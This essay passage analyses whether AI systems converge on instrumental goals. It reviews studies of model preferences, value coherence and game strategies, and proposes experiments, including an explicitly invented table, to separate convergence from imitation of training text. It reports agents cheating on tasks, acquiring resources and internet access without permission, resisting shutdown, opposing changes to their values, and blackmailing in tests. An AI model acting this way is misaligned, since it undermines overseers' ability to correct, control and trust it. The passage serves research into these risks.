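Proponents can also point to recent events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay published a year after the book of the same title, describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality. Omohundro included resources and survival in his list in 2008, well before any AI system could have behaved like this. Arepo, who also discusses the Hugging Face attack, criticises explanations of it that rely on instrumental convergence.

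The proponents deserve some credit for naming the kinds of misbehaviour that appeared, but how much depends on whether other views would also have predicted them. Anyone who thought, as Acemoglu does, that companies were rewarding models for completing tasks by any means might also have expected agents to seek unauthorised access. The prediction may also have helped cause the behaviour. For decades people have written about machines that resist shutdown, and developers trained models on that writing. If a model resists shutdown because it was trained on Omohundro's work, its behaviour is not independent evidence for his argument.

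### Whether models share values

The evidence so far concerns means. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for shared values by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species. They wanted to know whether the models merely repeat opinions or have a consistent system of values that shapes their decisions.

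They fitted each model's choices to a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ converts its input into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal. Suppose a clean river has an average utility of 1, a new paperclip factory has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model chooses the river with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If a few such numbers can predict thousands of choices, the choices are consistent with one another.

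Mazeika and colleagues found that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. Their choices fitted a utility function better, and fewer of their preferences were circular. Coherence arguments would lead us to expect this, but training does not normally expose models to money pumps, so the threat of exploitation probably didn't cause it. More capable models may simply be better at giving consistent answers.

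The models' preferences also became more alike as their capability increased. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data is the likely cause. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their values. This fits Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, but the models may have learned this answer from human writing, since many people would say the same.

A model could appear to have values of its own when it does not. For example, a model that always reported what the average person on the internet prefers would give coherent answers, and its answers would become more accurate as it improved. Two such models would agree because both would be describing the same people's preferences. Neither would necessarily act to bring about the outcomes it ranked highest.

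Forced choices create another difficulty. A model has to choose even if it barely favours one outcome, or favours it only because of how the question is phrased. If it makes the same choice every time, the method records a strong preference where a person might have said the options were equally good. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, which cancels any tendency to pick the first option but not other effects of phrasing.

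In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave models survey questions that researchers use to compare cultures, and changed features that shouldn't matter, such as the answer format. The models' apparent values shifted considerably. Their position on one cultural dimension also poorly predicted their position on others, and instructions to adopt a particular culture's outlook had erratic effects.

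These results do not directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, since a model could have firm preferences about saving lives and none about the matters in a cultural survey. But they do mean that coherent answers to one kind of question are weak evidence of stable values. *Utility Engineering* concludes that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control more autonomous systems. This follows only if the preferences a model states also guide what it does when it has tools and a task. Lynch and colleagues' blackmail tests suggest that a model's actions can differ greatly from its stated preferences, since most models would presumably say in a survey that blackmail is wrong.

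### Similar answers and different strategies

Models from different companies can give very similar answers even to questions with no single correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. In one example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

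Nothing about the task requires these answers, as with the story title that several Claude agents chose independently. People in many cultures might think of the river, but it is hard to see why separate minds would converge on the weaver. Shared training text is the most likely explanation, and developers may add to the effect by training new models on the output of older ones. Training that rewards the answers people like best could narrow the range further, since people rarely dislike a safe metaphor.

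Models can differ much more in strategy. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against one another and against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving and willing to return to cooperation after either side had defected.

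Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With the payoffs from the earlier example of two agents drawing river water, cooperation could last only if the chance of another round was at least 1/2. In one tournament that chance was only 1/4. Gemini cooperated far less there, as it should in theory, while OpenAI's models still cooperated in most rounds.

All the models had the same objective and payoffs, and all could explain the game, yet each company's models played in a recognisable way. This counts against the idea that the models had converged on the best means to a given end. The differences probably come from the later stages of training, when companies shape how their models behave towards people. An OpenAI model might also have cooperated because it valued cooperation for its own sake, in which case it was not really playing for the stated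 payoffs.

The models therefore seem more alike in their word choice and stated opinions, which they could have learned from the same text, than in their strategies. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect more agreement on strategy than on metaphors.

### Separating convergence from common descent

To test whether models have converged on a shared behaviour, researchers could vary both the text the models are trained on and whether the behaviour would serve their goals. They could train one group of models on ordinary text and another on text without stories about machines that resist shutdown, essays on AI risk or accounts of people fighting for their lives. They would then give both groups some tasks that shutdown would interrupt and others that a successor would complete equally well.

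Suppose the models interfered with shutdown at these invented rates:

| Training text | Survival helps with the task | Survival makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 50% |
| Filtered | 15% | 5% |

If filtering the text lowered interference by 45 percentage points and making survival useless lowered it by only 10, that would point to common descent. It would be good evidence of convergence if models trained on ordinary text instead interfered 60% of the time when survival was useful and 10% when it was useless, and models trained on filtered text did so 55% and 5% of the time. Usefulness would then account for 50 points and the text for only 5.

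Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. The models chose harmful actions more often when the researchers added documents in which AI systems behave badly, and adding documents in which they behave well reduced the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. What models read about AI can therefore change what they choose, as the imitation explanation predicts. But these models were small, and the researchers measured their answers to questions about what they would do, not their behaviour over a long task.

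The full experiment would be difficult with large models. Companies would have to train several from scratch, at great expense, and remove a theme that runs through much of fiction, history and biology. A model that had never read about anyone trying to survive might also be worse at planning in general, so lower interference could result from a failure to infer that survival was useful. Researchers would need to check that both groups were equally good at finding indirect means to other ends, such as repairing a tool before using it.

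A cheaper version would use existing models and vary only whether staying on helps a model finish its task. Researchers could tell a model that being switched off for an hour would help, perhaps because the computer would restart with more memory. A model reasoning from its goal should then accept the shutdown, while one imitating a threatened character might still resist.
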